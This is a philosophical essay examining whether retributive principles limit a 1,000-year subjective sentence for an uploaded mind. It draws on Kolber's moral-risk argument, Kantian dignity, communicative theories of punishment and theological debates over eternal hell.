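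One objection is that if a judge thinks the longest term is more likely to be right than the shortest, choosing a shorter term would increase the risk of injustice. Yost replies that every term in the range is proportionate enough to be just, so the judge risks no injustice by choosing a shorter one. His method reduces sentences modestly. A judge choosing among twenty-five, thirty and thirty-five years might settle on twenty-eight. The community might take some decades off its 1,000 years, but it would not come close to forty years.

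Yost also describes doubts that come from the courts' record rather than from the case at hand. A study of American federal offenders found that black men received sentences 13 per cent longer than those of white men, after the researchers controlled for age, education and criminal history. Nobody can tell which of these sentences are too long, but a judge who knows the pattern has a reason to shorten a black offender's sentence, even if nothing in the trial suggested bias.

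### Nine things a retributivist must believe

Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, extends the doubt to the whole case for retributive punishment. He argues that a retributivist who punishes someone has to believe at least nine propositions:

1. People have free will and whatever else moral responsibility requires.
2. Wrongdoers deserve to suffer or be punished.
3. It is possible to learn enough about an offender's past to assess what they deserve.
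4. The state may impose punishment.
5. This offender did what the court says.
6. The conduct was morally wrong.
7. The police and courts acted fairly enough.
8. The costs of the punishment do not grossly exceed its benefits.
9. The amount is not disproportionate.

A person who is 95 per cent confident of each of the nine claims is only about 63 per cent confident that all nine are true, because 0.95 to the ninth power is about 0.63. To be 95 per cent confident of all nine, they would need to be about 99.5 per cent confident of each.

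Kolber thinks no reasonable person can be that confident that offenders deserve their sentences. In a survey of professional philosophers, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their choices even if physical causes determine them, and 12 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that nobody has free will. Sentence lengths also vary greatly between countries. In figures Kolber quotes, the average offender served five months in the Netherlands, 29 in the United States and 140 in Colombia. He concludes that the only way to be quite confident of not overpunishing is to "dramatically underpunish", perhaps with one month in prison for rape and two for murder. But sentences that short might not justify the cost of having prisons.

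Stephen Galoob, in *Kolber's Teaser*, objects to the multiplication. If a team has a 50 per cent chance of winning the Super Bowl and its quarterback has a 50 per cent chance of being named the game's most valuable player, the chance of both is well above 25 per cent, because the award nearly always goes to the winning side. Kolber's propositions are connected too. But Kolber asks readers to rate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying such ratings is correct however closely the propositions are connected. Galoob's point does suggest that some of the later ratings should be higher. Anyone who accepts that wrongdoers deserve punishment, for example, will be more than 95 per cent sure that torture is wrong.

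Mary Sigler's reply, *Humility, Not Doubt*, makes a more fundamental objection, that Kolber commits a category mistake. Whether a certain person fired a gun is an empirical question, and a video recording can make one answer more probable. Whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer is a moral question that no test can settle. Sigler argues that people can only see how well the belief fits with their other convictions, and that they are entitled to hold it until they meet a better argument. She also denies that disagreement counts against a moral belief. In an example she borrows from Ronald Dworkin, millions of people report seeing unicorns of wildly different sizes. Their disagreement would be evidence against unicorns, because real ones would have produced more uniform reports, but nobody has shown that moral truths should produce agreement in that way. In her view, retributivists should always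 be ready to hear a better argument, which is what she means by humility, but they need not express their confidence as a percentage.

Jeppsson takes the opposite view of disagreement. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $45 per person and the other gets $47, both should become less certain of their answers. She thinks philosophers who disagree about desert are in the same position, except that they have no independent way to check who is right.

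Kolber's argument works with phrases like "somewhat confident" as well as with figures like "95 per cent", which Sigler is right to call artificial when the question is whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Anyone who is always open to a better argument has admitted that they may be wrong. This admission matters most for the amount of punishment, because someone can be firmly convinced that murderers deserve punishment and still have no idea whether 400 years or 1,000 is closer to what they deserve.

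Emad Atiq offers retributivists another reply in *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* He argues that retributivism forbids punishing someone you *know* to be undeserving, but does not forbid taking the risk of punishing an undeserving person. A government may distribute a vaccine against a debilitating disease even though it is bound to kill somebody in a large population. Similarly, Atiq thinks a state may punish someone when it is only 50 per cent confident that they deserve it, if the benefits, such as preventing crime, outweigh the risk. This argument is of little help to the community in the running case, which punishes to give the offender what they deserve and claims no such benefit.

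Kolber moved towards consequentialism and defended it in a 2024 book, *Punishment for the Greater Good*. Ryu and Sewell, in *Punishing to Send a Message*, reply that a theory that justifies punishment by the message it expresses can avoid his objections to retributivism. Hanna (2023) thinks punishment is too morally risky to continue, but notes that few philosophers who share the worry want to abolish it, and most want to reform it or drop certain justifications for it. An outsider talking to the community would do better to raise doubts about guilt than about free will, since its members already accept, by holding trials, that they can be wrong about guilt, while as retributivists they presumably settled the question of free will long ago.

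### A mistake at a million times normal speed

Suppose the community has convicted the wrong mind. At the planned speed, the innocent mind will serve its 1,000 subjective years in less than nine hours, so a lawyer who starts an appeal the next morning will be too late to spare it any of them. A court that frees an ordinary prisoner ten years into a forty-year sentence cannot return those ten years, but it can still cancel the remaining thirty.

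After Governor Ryan commuted the sentences of everyone on death row in Illinois in 2003, some scholars called the decision a disaster from a retributivist point of view. Markel (2005) replied in *State, Be Not Proud* that retributive justice permitted the commutations and might even have required them, partly because it calls for modesty in how a state punishes.

The replies to Kolber do not help the community either. Atiq agrees that ignorance would not excuse officials who could look up which innocent people their policy will imprison and choose not to, because their ignorance would come from a failure to inquire. A community that completes a sentence before anyone can appeal has also cut off inquiry. Humility, as Sigler describes it, requires people to remain open to better arguments, but one made the next day would be too late to help this prisoner. So even a retributivist who rejects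 every probability in Kolber's paper has a reason to object to the speed of the punishment.

The community might answer that it could pause the convicted mind for twenty years, hear every appeal and then run the sentence in a day. This would be a large improvement, but evidence that emerged in the twenty-first year would still come too late. The community could also run one subjective year of the sentence each month and review the case in between, so that the full term took 83 calendar years. If the real murderer confessed after ten calendar years, the innocent mind would have served 120 subjective years, compared with 1,000 if the sentence had run in a day and ten if it had run at normal speed.

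Another possible answer is for the community to keep a copy of the mind from before the sentence and restore it if the conviction proved mistaken. The restored mind would not remember the punishment, but an innocent mind would still have suffered for 1,000 years.

Retributivists do have one reason to punish quickly. Tomlin (2014), in *Time and retribution*, considers whether they should be indifferent between long, light punishments and short, sharp ones of the same total amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have reason to prefer the short ones, because over a long sentence the offender may die, or change so much that it is no longer reasonable to punish them. For an uploaded mind in secure storage, the risk of death may be small. The risk of change depends mainly on how much subjective time the offender lives through, which is 1,000 years whether the mind runs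 fast or slowly. The community therefore gains little, in retributive terms, by completing the sentence within a day.

These considerations make a strong case for punishment that is slow, or at least easy to interrupt, and for shorter terms when people are unsure what a crime deserves. They give no reason for restraint when an offender's guilt and desert are certain. If complete recordings of the crime survive and every member of the community is sure that it deserves 1,000 years, the expected-loss calculation gives 1,000 years, however heavily it weights excess punishment. The community could run the sentence at normal speed and review it every month without ever finding a reason to stop.

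## What a punishment must leave intact in the person punished

Even if a community is certain that an offender is guilty and that the crime deserves 1,000 years of punishment, there must be somebody to punish for all of that time. Most retributivists think punishment responds to a responsible person's wrong, and several have built theories about what that response should achieve. Such a theory can limit punishment without measuring its amount, because some treatment would leave the offender unable to take part in what the punishment is meant to achieve.

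### Kant on the humanity of the condemned

Kant set a limit of this kind in the same passage in which he insisted on death for murderers. The execution, he wrote, must involve no mistreatment that could make "the humanity in the person suffering it into something abominable" (Mary Gregor's translation, reprinted in Duindam). Ataner, in *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide*, gives the German, where the last words are *zum Scheusal machen*. A *Scheusal* is a monster or an object of horror. Kant was concerned with what the treatment makes of the person, and he applied the ban even where his theory is harshest.

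Kant wrote that a court may take away a criminal's "civil personality", the standing of a citizen with legal rights, but not the "innate personality" that every human being has. Because of this innate personality, nobody may use a criminal merely as a tool. In a passage on forgiveness, Kant also wrote that nobody may punish out of hatred.

Yost (2010), in *Kant's Justification of the Death Penalty Reconsidered*, reads Kant's scale of punishments as having an upper threshold. A state may not rape a rapist or draw and quarter a criminal, however well the penalty matches the crime. The threshold also excludes prolonged torture, which may be worse than death and so would rank above execution on a scale based on severity alone. Yost's test is whether a person who reasons morally could will the punishment for themselves. The test is somewhat circular, since such a person refuses anything that violates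 their dignity, and Yost does not think it settles every case. For murder, he adapts Kant's example of an honourable man and a scoundrel who must choose between death and a lifetime of convict labour. The honourable man chooses death because murder has stained his dignity and living on could not remove the stain.

Someone who would rather die than serve one lifetime of convict labour would hardly will a thousand years of it. But an outsider who used this argument against such a sentence would be arguing for the offender's execution. Ataner offers a way to avoid that result. Kant held that suicide is irrational because practical reason, the capacity to make moral laws and follow them, cannot authorise its own destruction without contradiction. Ataner argues that citizens who make the criminal law together cannot consistently authorise executions either, although Kant himself thought they could.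 If this is right, the argument should also apply to torment that permanently destroyed an uploaded mind's reason but left the program running, since reason is what Ataner wants to protect.

On Kant's view, the offender must remain able to set purposes and judge them, and officials must treat the offender as someone who can. This limits how someone may be punished much more than for how long. Kant accepted lifelong penalties, and a ban on degrading treatment does not settle whether a tolerable prison may hold someone for 40 years or for 1,000.

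### Debts and defeats

Herbert Morris derived the right to be punished from a more basic right to be treated as a person. *The right to punishment*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, explains that he compared punishment with therapy as ways of controlling harmful behaviour. Therapy treats a crime as a symptom to cure, not as something a person chose to do, and Morris thought that punishment respects criminals' rights better. He also held that the right to be treated as a person is absolute and that nobody can lose it. The offender in the running case would therefore still have this right in the last year of the sentence.

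Morris explained punishment as the repayment of a debt, an idea Dagger (2011) sets out in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*. Everyone benefits when others restrain themselves from violence and deceit. A criminal enjoys that benefit without accepting the same restraint, and punishment takes away this unfair advantage. A debt ends when it is paid, so Morris's theory implies an end date, after which the offender is level with everyone else again. But Morris measured the debt partly by the seriousness of the interest that the offender invaded and partly by the offender's state of mind, so a community could accept his theory and still think that torture and murder create a debt of 1,000 years.

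The philosopher Jean Hampton admired Morris's essay but found its view of crime "odd, even disturbing". Decent people do not experience the law against rape as a burden they would love to throw off, so it is strange to describe a rapist as someone who has gained an advantage over them. Hampton thought that the wrong lies in degrading the victim. The offender acts as if they were worth more than the victim, and retribution "is about denying a false claim of relative value". It does this by defeating the offender on the victim's behalf. (Dagger thinks she was unfair to Morris, whose criminals also act as if they were superior to the people they exploit.)

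If punishment affirms that offender and victim have equal worth, it must not treat the offender as worthless, because that would replace one false claim with another. A community that took twenty-five times as much from the offender as the victim lost would seem to be claiming that the victim was worth twenty-five offenders. The community could dispute the figure, and Hampton's theory doesn't make such losses any easier to compare. But the theory does give the community a reason to avoid excess, and that reason comes from the purpose of punishment.

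Hampton's later theory does not require the offender to understand the punishment. In 1984 she had defended punishment as moral education, "an attempt, by someone who cares, to improve a wayward person". She later gave this up as the main justification, partly because it neglected victims and partly because the lesson would be lost on some criminals, such as revolutionary zealots and sociopaths, and there would then be no good reason to punish them. In her later theory, punishment defeats the offender, and this can reaffirm the victim's worth even if the offender never understands it. The theory can therefore justify punishing sociopaths, but it gives no clear reason to stop when an offender loses their understanding halfway through a sentence. It also doesn't specify when punishment must end. Further suffering adds nothing once the defeat is complete, but a community could place that point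 very late.

### Penance and the return to normal relations

The British philosopher Antony Duff thinks punishment should be a way of communicating with the offender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls views like his communicative retributivism. On these views, wrongdoers deserve censure, but it is doubtful that they deserve hard treatment for its own sake, and one reason to impose it is to give the censure meaning. As Bennett describes Duff's position, offenders deserve treatment that could be a meaningful penance. To do penance, an offender has to understand the charge, recognise the crime as their own and be capable of regretting it. However, Duff argues that offenders who repent and voluntarily take on hardships do not remove others' right to punish them unless they have also faced public criticism and ostracism.

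*Punishment and Crime* discusses Duff's objection that utilitarian punishment sacrifices the criminal for the good of other people. A penance seems to do something similar if it continues after the offender has lost the ability to take part in it, since only the punishers and the public could then benefit.

Hill argues in *Respect for Humanity* that people who argue with a wrongdoer, even furiously, presume that the wrongdoer "can be reached", while people who feel cold contempt have decided that the conversation is over. A prison sentence could begin as an expression of anger and become one of contempt, even if conditions in the prison stayed the same. Hill adds that his account needs qualifications for some people, including mass murderers and sociopaths. These are also the people a community would be most tempted to punish for centuries.

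A penance normally ends, and the person can then return to ordinary life. But some people do penance until they die, so the idea of penance does not determine how long a punishment should last. Duff also thinks that persistent dangerous offenders may effectively forfeit their right to be treated as equal citizens, so any rule that offenders must be able to return could have exceptions.

Bennett's own theory implies more clearly that punishment must end. He starts from the everyday practice of marking important events with fitting actions, such as carrying a relative's coffin to the grave. A serious wrong also needs marking. Others would fail to take it seriously if they kept treating the wrongdoer as though nothing had happened, so they make a "partial and temporary" withdrawal of the respect and recognition they normally owe. The state makes the offender do what a properly apologetic person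 would do willingly, and then normal relations can resume. Since the withdrawal is only partial, the offender keeps some claim to respect throughout, and must still be able to resume those relations when it ends.

The meaning of "temporary" is unclear for an uploaded mind. The community would withdraw respect for less than nine hours, which its members could fairly call unusually brief for a punishment. But the offender would experience 1,000 years of it, then return to neighbours who were one day older. They could hardly resume a relationship that the offender had last taken part in ten centuries earlier. Even so, Bennett's standard might allow the punishment, because it depends on what a properly apologetic offender would undertake, and Moore's imagined murderer, who feels guilty unto death, might undertake almost anything.

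### When the wrongdoer is no longer there

These theories suggest an argument against very long sentences that rests mainly on beliefs the community already holds.

1. Only the person who did the wrong deserves to suffer for it.
2. Punishment includes censure, and people can censure only someone who is able to understand it.
3. After enough centuries of suffering, the mind that remains will either no longer be that person or no longer understand.
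4. From then on its suffering is undeserved, and the community's own rule against undeserved punishment forbids it.

No retributivist would reject the premise that only the guilty can be punished. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* quotes Susan Dimock's view that a penal system can victimise innocent people but cannot punish them. If the mind in year 900 is not the one that committed the crime, the community is no longer punishing anyone in Dimock's sense.

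The second step has support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where Alec Walen asks whether someone who might deserve punishment could be responsible for wrongdoing, and whether they can appreciate the punishment as condemnation rather than just hard treatment. Small children and animals may meet neither condition. Someone who committed a crime while sane and later lost their reason was responsible for it but can no longer appreciate the condemnation. Centuries of torment could easily leave an offender in this condition.

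A retributivist could reject this step, because suffering requires no understanding. Berman reports that, on the dominant view, wrongdoers deserve simply "to suffer". Walen thinks that retributivists should not rest their theory on that idea. If suffering were good whatever its connection with a particular crime, they would have to tally each person's deeds over a whole life, and people could do good deeds in advance to offset a later offence. Victor Tadros has pointed out another strange result. If someone already in pain committed a crime, the pain would become fitting, so the crime would in one respect have improved matters. Walen concludes that suffering has retributive value only when someone imposes it for a wrong.

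His reasoning is persuasive, but it shows only that the *punishers* must connect the suffering with the crime. The claim that the offender must also make the connection depends on the punishment being meant as censure. A community that wants to blame the offender for the crime, as most retributivists do, needs an offender who can understand the blame, but a community that wants only to hurt the offender does not.

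The third step, a prediction, is the weakest part of the argument. An offender who was forty at the time of the crime will have lived for 1,040 subjective years when the sentence ends. Their life before the sentence will make up less than 4 per cent of that total, and the six months of the crime about one part in two thousand. Nobody has lived that long, so nobody knows how much of the original person would be left. Courts have convicted people in their nineties for crimes they committed in their twenties, which suggests that seventy years is not enough to break the tie between a person and their crime. If being the same person requires only that each day's mind grows out of the previous day's, the tie might never break. It weakens with time only if desert also depends on how much memory and character a person has kept. Tomlin worries that a prisoner may change so much that punishing them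 is no longer reasonable, which suggests that retributivists have reason to think desert does depend on this.

An offender may lose the ability to understand the punishment whatever theory of identity one holds, and even a small yearly risk of this adds up. Suppose the chance of permanently losing that ability is one in a thousand in each subjective year. (The figure is invented, and torment could well make it higher.) The chance that the loss has already happened passes 20 per cent after about 223 years and reaches 63 per cent by the end of the sentence. Someone who considers a year of undeserved punishment four times as bad as leaving out a deserved year should end the punishment when the chance reaches 20 per cent. By that standard, members who had no doubt about the crime or the deserved term would still have to cut the sentence by more than three-quarters, unless they could check whether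 the offender still understood the punishment.

### A mind kept fit for punishment

A community that runs minds on computers would probably have such a way. It could pause the sentence every ten years to examine the offender, and end it if their understanding had gone. It could also repair the damage. If software kept the memory of the crime clear and prevented any breakdown, the offender might be as lucid in the last year as in the first, and the third step of the argument would fail.

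One objection, from Morris's theory, is that to keep adjusting a person's mind is to manage them as a patient, which is what he disliked about therapy. The community could reply that ordinary prisons treat inmates who fall ill, and nobody thinks this denies that they are persons. But a prison doctor treats inmates for their own good, whereas these repairs would only keep the offender able to go on suffering. This difference seems important, but it concerns the respect that people owe the offender, so a community that cares only about desert could ignore it.

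Another difficulty is deciding how much change the repairs should prevent. A mind that could never learn or change its attitude would no longer respond to reasons, and it is hard to see how anyone could censure it. The repairs would therefore have to stop the mind from breaking down while still letting it grow. Over 1,000 years, however, the offender may grow into someone very unlike the person who committed the crime, and after several centuries that growth alone might weaken the offender's desert.

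The community could avoid this by saving a copy of the offender's mind on the day of sentencing and restoring it every ten years, repeating the same decade of punishment a hundred times. The offender would never be more than ten years from the crime and would always understand the charge.

It isn't clear that anyone would then have served 1,000 years. If every restored mind is the same person, the offender has served the full term but never remembers more than a decade of it. If each is a different person, the community has punished a hundred people for ten years each for a crime that at most one of them committed. Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle such questions. A community that considers undeserved punishment much worse than leniency would have to treat that doubt as a reason not to begin the second run.

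Restoration also conflicts with any theory on which punishment should move the offender toward some end. An offender who came to regret the crime in the ninth year would lose that regret in the tenth, so nobody could complete a penance or earn a return to normal relations. In Morris's terms, the offender would owe a debt, and the creditor would keep erasing the record of what had been repaid. Defenders of Duff or Bennett could therefore object that the community was defeating the purpose of its own punishment.

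But this complaint matters only to a community that shares the purpose. Another community may believe only that the offender deserves 1,000 years of suffering and should know what it is for. If its members are confident that restoration preserves identity, the method gives them what they want. According to the argument from understanding, long sentences are wrong because they damage the mind, but the technology that makes such sentences possible may also be able to prevent or undo that damage.

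### Whether dignity comes from outside

The argument from understanding also does not rule out torturing someone for all 1,000 years, as long as their mind stays stable and lucid. Most retributivists would say that torture is wrong anyway, and Claire Finkelstein challenged them in 2004 to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote that their theory "was supposed itself to answer the question of which punishments are morally acceptable". The rule of an eye for an eye at least offered an answer, since it derived the penalty from the crime. She argued that once retributivists give up that rule, they cannot explain why people accept prison, fines and community service but reject torture, shaming punishments and forced sterilisation.

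Walen replies that retributivists never had a reason to take on this task. Proportionality excludes punishments that are too severe, and retributivists can exclude cruel or degrading ones on another ground, such as respect for human dignity. This is a convincing defence of retributivism, because a theory of desert does not have to cover all of morality, just as a theory of fair wages does not have to explain why employers may not beat their staff.

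The reply is a problem for anyone who hoped that retribution would limit itself. Nozick's limit was internal because the reason for punishing ends when the offender has suffered what they deserve. But if the community stopped believing in dignity, it would have as much reason as before to torment the offender. A ban based on dignity therefore restrains retribution from outside, as human rights treaties and the pity of guards do. None of the community's three principles includes the ban, since the third forbids only excess.

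Kant's followers can answer that desert and dignity have the same source. People can deserve punishment only because they can govern themselves by reasons, and for Kant that ability also gives them a claim to respect. On this view, nobody can rely on the offender's responsibility to justify the sentence and then disregard it when choosing the method. The ban therefore follows from Kant's version of retributivism, but other versions do not have to accept it. Although it is a bleak view of persons, a community can consistently hold that only responsible people deserve punishment and that their responsibility protects them only from excessive punishment.

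Whether the community really holds that view depends partly on why its members condemn the crime. If they object only to the victim's pain and lost years of life, they have said nothing about dignity. If they say, as Hampton would, that the offender degraded a person, they already believe that persons have a worth others may not violate. They would have to explain how this offender lost that worth yet remained enough of a person to deserve punishment.

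## Crimes said to deserve unlimited punishment

A rule against punishing people more than they deserve can end a punishment only if they deserve a finite amount. If some crimes deserve endless punishment, the community in the running case could apply every principle of proportion honestly and never have to release the offender. Christian theologians defended endless punishment for centuries, and several argued that it was proportionate.

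### An offence against God

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became Archbishop of Canterbury, gave a famous argument of this kind in *Cur Deus Homo*, a dialogue with his pupil Boso. Anselm expects Boso to agree that satisfaction for a sin "should be proportionate to guilt". He then describes a tiny sin, in which Boso looks in a certain direction after God has told him not to. Boso admits that he should not look even to save the whole of creation, or infinitely many worlds as full of creatures as this one. Anselm concludes that a sinner must give God something greater than whatever should have kept him from sinning, and that nobody has anything that valuable.

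The example shows how strong Anselm thought the duty to obey God was, but breaking a strong duty isn't always terrible. Many people believe that a judge must not knowingly convict an innocent person even to prevent a riot that would kill ten others, but they need not think the wrongful conviction is worse than ten deaths.

The American preacher Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758) argued that infinite punishment is proportionate to sin against God. He thought that people are obliged to love and obey a being in proportion to how much it deserves love and obedience. Because God is infinitely worthy of both, he reasoned, the obligation to God is infinite, and breaking it is an infinite evil.

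Effingham (2024), in *Would God Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?*, divides the argument into the claims that every immoral act injures God as well as its other victims and that any injury to God deserves infinite punishment. If both are true, someone who steals a chocolate bar deserves hell, just as a murderer does.

The claim that every wrong also wrongs God looks doubtful, because most thieves are not thinking about God and some have never heard of him. Jonathan Kvanvig gives the defenders' answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*. A vandal can wrong the Rockefellers by destroying their property without knowing who owns it, and anyone who harms an infant also wrongs its parents. Harming children stops wronging their parents in this way as the children become independent. But if God keeps everything in existence from moment to moment, as many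 theologians believe, nobody ever becomes independent of God.

The second claim is weaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* supports it by arguing that killing a person is worse than killing a neighbour's dog, so a crime's seriousness may rise with its victim's status. But few people now think that a human victim's rank should affect how serious a crime is. Effingham points out that countries punish attacks on presidents severely to protect democracy, but God needs no protection from the consequences of a theft.

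He finds moral character more promising than rank. Stealing £100,000 from a hard-working doctor who volunteers at weekends seems worse than stealing it from a corrupt politician, and God's character is infinitely good. But this doesn't make the deserved punishment infinite, because punishment could always increase with the victim's goodness without ever passing a fixed maximum. Similarly, if someone writes a cheque for £250, then one for £125, and keeps halving the amount forever, the total never exceeds £500. A man who urinates on a church might deserve a £25 fine, or £35 if a busload of nuns saw him, but he would not deserve to lose a hand even if they were all saints.

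A believer can answer that human intuitions fail when the victim is infinitely good. Effingham accepts that this makes endless punishment logically possible, but he thinks the evidence people have supports a maximum deserved punishment. He seems right, since the believer is now saying only that a reason for endless punishment might exist, without offering one.

Kvanvig rejects the second claim for a different reason. Even if every sin wrongs God and is infinitely bad, the punishment a person deserves also depends on what they intended. Causing a death is among the worst things anyone can do to a human being, yet a driver who kills someone in a pure accident may deserve no punishment at all. So infinite badness is not enough for infinite desert. This argument is weaker when people sin on purpose. In Nozick's formula, r × H, an infinite H gives an infinite result for every r above zero, so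 an offender one-tenth responsible would deserve as much punishment as one fully responsible. Kvanvig's reply works for intentional sins only if responsibility limits punishment in some way other than by multiplying the harm.

According to the blog Analytic Scholasticism (2013), the American philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams observed that even if the argument succeeded, God could save everyone while treating them all fairly and nobody worse than they deserve. To show that justice requires hell, the argument's defenders also need the principle that a just person treats nobody better than they deserve. In a footnote to *Hell and the God of Justice* (1975), Adams notes that this principle fits badly with Anselm's own belief that God forgives sinners because of Christ's suffering. Infinite desert would therefore remove the upper limit on punishment without obliging anyone to punish forever, unless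 leniency were unjust.

### What Aquinas thought was infinite

Thomas Aquinas accepted only part of the infinite-offence argument, though writers often list him among its defenders. In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, he begins each question with arguments for the answer he will reject. One of these arguments is that striking a sovereign is worse than striking a private individual, so a sin against God must deserve infinite punishment.

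Aquinas replies that a sin has two parts, each with its own penalty. Turning away from God, who is an infinite good, brings the "pain of loss", which is the loss of God and is infinite because God is. Turning towards a finite created thing, such as money, brings the "pain of sense", which is finite and which other theologians illustrate with fire. Aquinas adds that if sins deserved an infinite quantity of punishment, all mortal sins (those serious enough to separate a person from God) would deserve the same punishment, because one infinite is not greater than another.

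Aquinas thought that the damned would suffer forever, because he considered the length of a punishment separately from its severity. Severity depends on how grave the sin was, and length depends on whether the damage can be repaired. A doctor can remove something that blocks a person's sight, but only God can restore the power of sight once it is lost. In the same way, a mortal sin destroys the love that joins a person to God, and the sinner can't restore it alone. The punishment lasts as long as this disorder does. Aquinas says that the eternity of a punishment does not correspond to the quantity of the sin. Even original sin, the least of all sins according to one objection he answers, brings an everlasting penalty.

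People who measure punishment by total suffering will object that even a mild pain becomes infinite if it never ends or fades. Aquinas knew this objection and answered that the length and severity of a punishment follow different rules. He also pointed out that courts never match the length of a punishment to the length of the crime, and that a murder that takes a moment may be punished with life in prison. This is a good argument against requiring the two lengths to match, but it does not show that the total amount of suffering is irrelevant.

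Aquinas's theory gives the community less support than it might hope for, because the only infinite penalty in it is the loss of God, which no court can impose. A court can impose suffering, but Aquinas says that its severity must have a limit. He allows it to last forever, but only because the sinner remains turned away from God, and a judge cannot know whether that will always be true.

### The will to sin forever

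Aquinas also quotes Gregory the Great, a sixth-century pope, who wrote that the wicked would like to live forever so that they could sin forever. Rooney (2024) defends a version of this idea in *'Hell? Yes!'*, arguing that a person who commits a serious sin prefers something else to God and will keep that preference unless God changes it. On this view, the sinner need not have thought about God at all, just as someone can choose water instead of milk without thinking about milk.

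Adams replied that wanting to do something forever is not as bad as doing it forever. In her example, Brown wants to torture Black forever, but Black dies after thirty years of torture, and Brown is disappointed that he has to stop. Brown is very wicked, but his desire might have ended one day. If he had gone on torturing Black forever, he would also have gone on wanting to.

Analytic Scholasticism objects that thirty years and a single instant are equally small next to eternity, so Adams cannot explain why the length of Brown's desire should matter. But Adams only needs the claim that Brown, who might have changed, has done less than a man who never changes, and that claim does not require comparing finite periods with each other.

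The issue also arises outside theology. If H in Nozick's formula includes intended harm, someone who starts a program meant to torment a mind forever deserves infinite punishment, even if the police stop it after a day. Adams's example gives retributivists a reason to give intended harm less weight than actual harm, but it doesn't show how much less.

The German philosopher Leibniz defended endless punishment by arguing that the damned go on committing new sins, each of which earns new punishment. The study *Leibniz on eternal punishment* quotes a private note from 1705 in which he wrote that "there is no eternal punishment unless sin is also eternal". On this view, sinners are "always damnable but never damned", because God never passes a final sentence on them. Leibniz explained that a soul that dies hating God has no body to give it new sensations, so it dwells on its hatred, which grows.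 The scientist Nicholas Steno asked him why such a soul could not think about the rest of its life instead, and Leibniz wrote no answer.

The theologian William Lane Craig uses the same argument in Reasonable Faith's *Do the Damned in Hell Accrue Further Punishment?* (2008), although he prefers the argument from infinite gravity. He compares the damned to a prisoner on a short sentence who keeps committing petty crimes in jail. Suppose such a prisoner insults a guard every four weeks. If each insult adds six weeks to his sentence, the time left to serve keeps growing and he will never get out, but if each adds only one week, he will eventually go free.

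The argument from continuing offences departs less from ordinary retributivism than the other arguments for endless punishment, because each part of the punishment is for a particular wrong. For the same reason, it can't justify a long sentence fixed in advance. The community would have to wait for the offender to do something new, decide how bad it was and punish only that. If the offender stopped offending, the punishment would have to end. The community would also share the blame for some of the new offences, such as a prisoner cursing his tormentors, because the torment provokes them.

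### Hells that end

Believers have also argued that divine punishment ends. Mishnah Eduyot 2:10, part of an early collection of Jewish law, lists five judgments that last twelve months, including those of the generation drowned in the Flood and of the wicked in Gehenna, the place of punishment after death. The number comes from a verse in Isaiah about one month following another. Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri takes the same verse to mean only the period from Passover to Shavuot, about seven weeks. Posen Library's *Limited Time in Hell* dates the text to between 70 and 220 CE.

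Rabbinic tradition limited punishment for most sinners, though some of its teachers made exceptions for the worst. In the Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah, transgressors also spend twelve months in Gehenna (*Tractate Sanhedrin*, trans. Herbert Danby, 1919). But a Talmudic passage on Sefaria records the school of Shammai's view that the wholly wicked will be sealed for Gehenna at the final judgment, and quotes a verse about "everlasting contempt". In a passage on hebrewbible.app, people who laid hands on the Temple will still exist after Gehenna has been destroyed.

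Most Muslim theologians have held that unbelievers stay in hell forever. Two scholars in fourteenth-century Damascus, Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, questioned this, and Effingham mentions them as raising much the same problem about hell as Christian philosophers do. Ibn Qayyim pointed out that the Qur'an says the damned will remain in the fire "except as your Lord wills", but calls the reward of the blessed a gift without interruption. He also appealed to the saying that God's mercy outstrips his wrath. He thought the fire purifies people and so has no purpose once they are pure.

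Ibn al-Qayyim bases his limit on mercy and the aim of purification, so a strict retributivist could reject it. The Mishnah's twelve months are more useful to an outsider because the text calls them a *judgment*. A community that accepts the Mishnah believes that God's sentence on the wicked lasts a year, so its members would have to explain why their court needed a sentence of 1,000 years.

### Whether courts may copy God

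If the members instead believe in an endless hell, they might think that this allows them to punish without limit too. Two passages seem to support this view. Anselm wrote that vengeance belongs only to God, but that God acts through earthly rulers when they punish rightly. Aquinas wrote that life imprisonment and execution represent, in their own way, the eternity of God's punishment.

Aquinas describes three orders that a sinner can offend against: the sinner's own reason, human government and God's government of the universe. An offence against the first is punished by remorse, against the second by other people and against the third by God. A human court is responsible for the second. If the infinite part of a crime is the offence against God, it belongs to the third, and a court that tried to punish it would be punishing an offence that is God's to punish. Effingham makes a similar point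 about forgiveness when he says that a mugger should apologise to the victim, not the judge.

Applying God's standard of punishment would also undermine the community's own system of justice. On Anselm's account, even the smallest deliberate sin is too grave for anyone to repay, so a court that used his standard would have to punish shoplifters as severely as torturers. People who hold that all sins offend God infinitely still want courts to punish a thief less than a murderer, so they already think that courts should use another measure.

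Some defenders of hell say that humans cannot judge whether it is just. Modern Reformation's *Hell and the Nature of God* criticises Adams for choosing between ideas of God on grounds outside the Bible. This may protect the doctrine from her objections, but it also makes hell harder to use as a model for other punishments. If people cannot judge whether a divine punishment is just, they cannot know which of its features make it just.

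### A million victims

Even without religion, a community can arrive at enormous sentences by adding up the suffering of many victims. Suppose someone creates a million conscious minds that exist only as running programs, and torments each for one subjective year. If the offender must suffer as much as all the victims did together, the sentence is a million subjective years, which would take one calendar year at a million times normal speed. If the victims' minds all ran at that speed simultaneously, the crime itself would take 32 seconds.

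Courts have added up victims in this way. In 1989 a Thai court sentenced Chamoy Thipyaso to 141,078 years in prison for defrauding more than 16,000 people through a pyramid scheme she ran, or nearly nine years per victim. Thai law allowed her to serve no more than twenty years, and she left prison after about eight.

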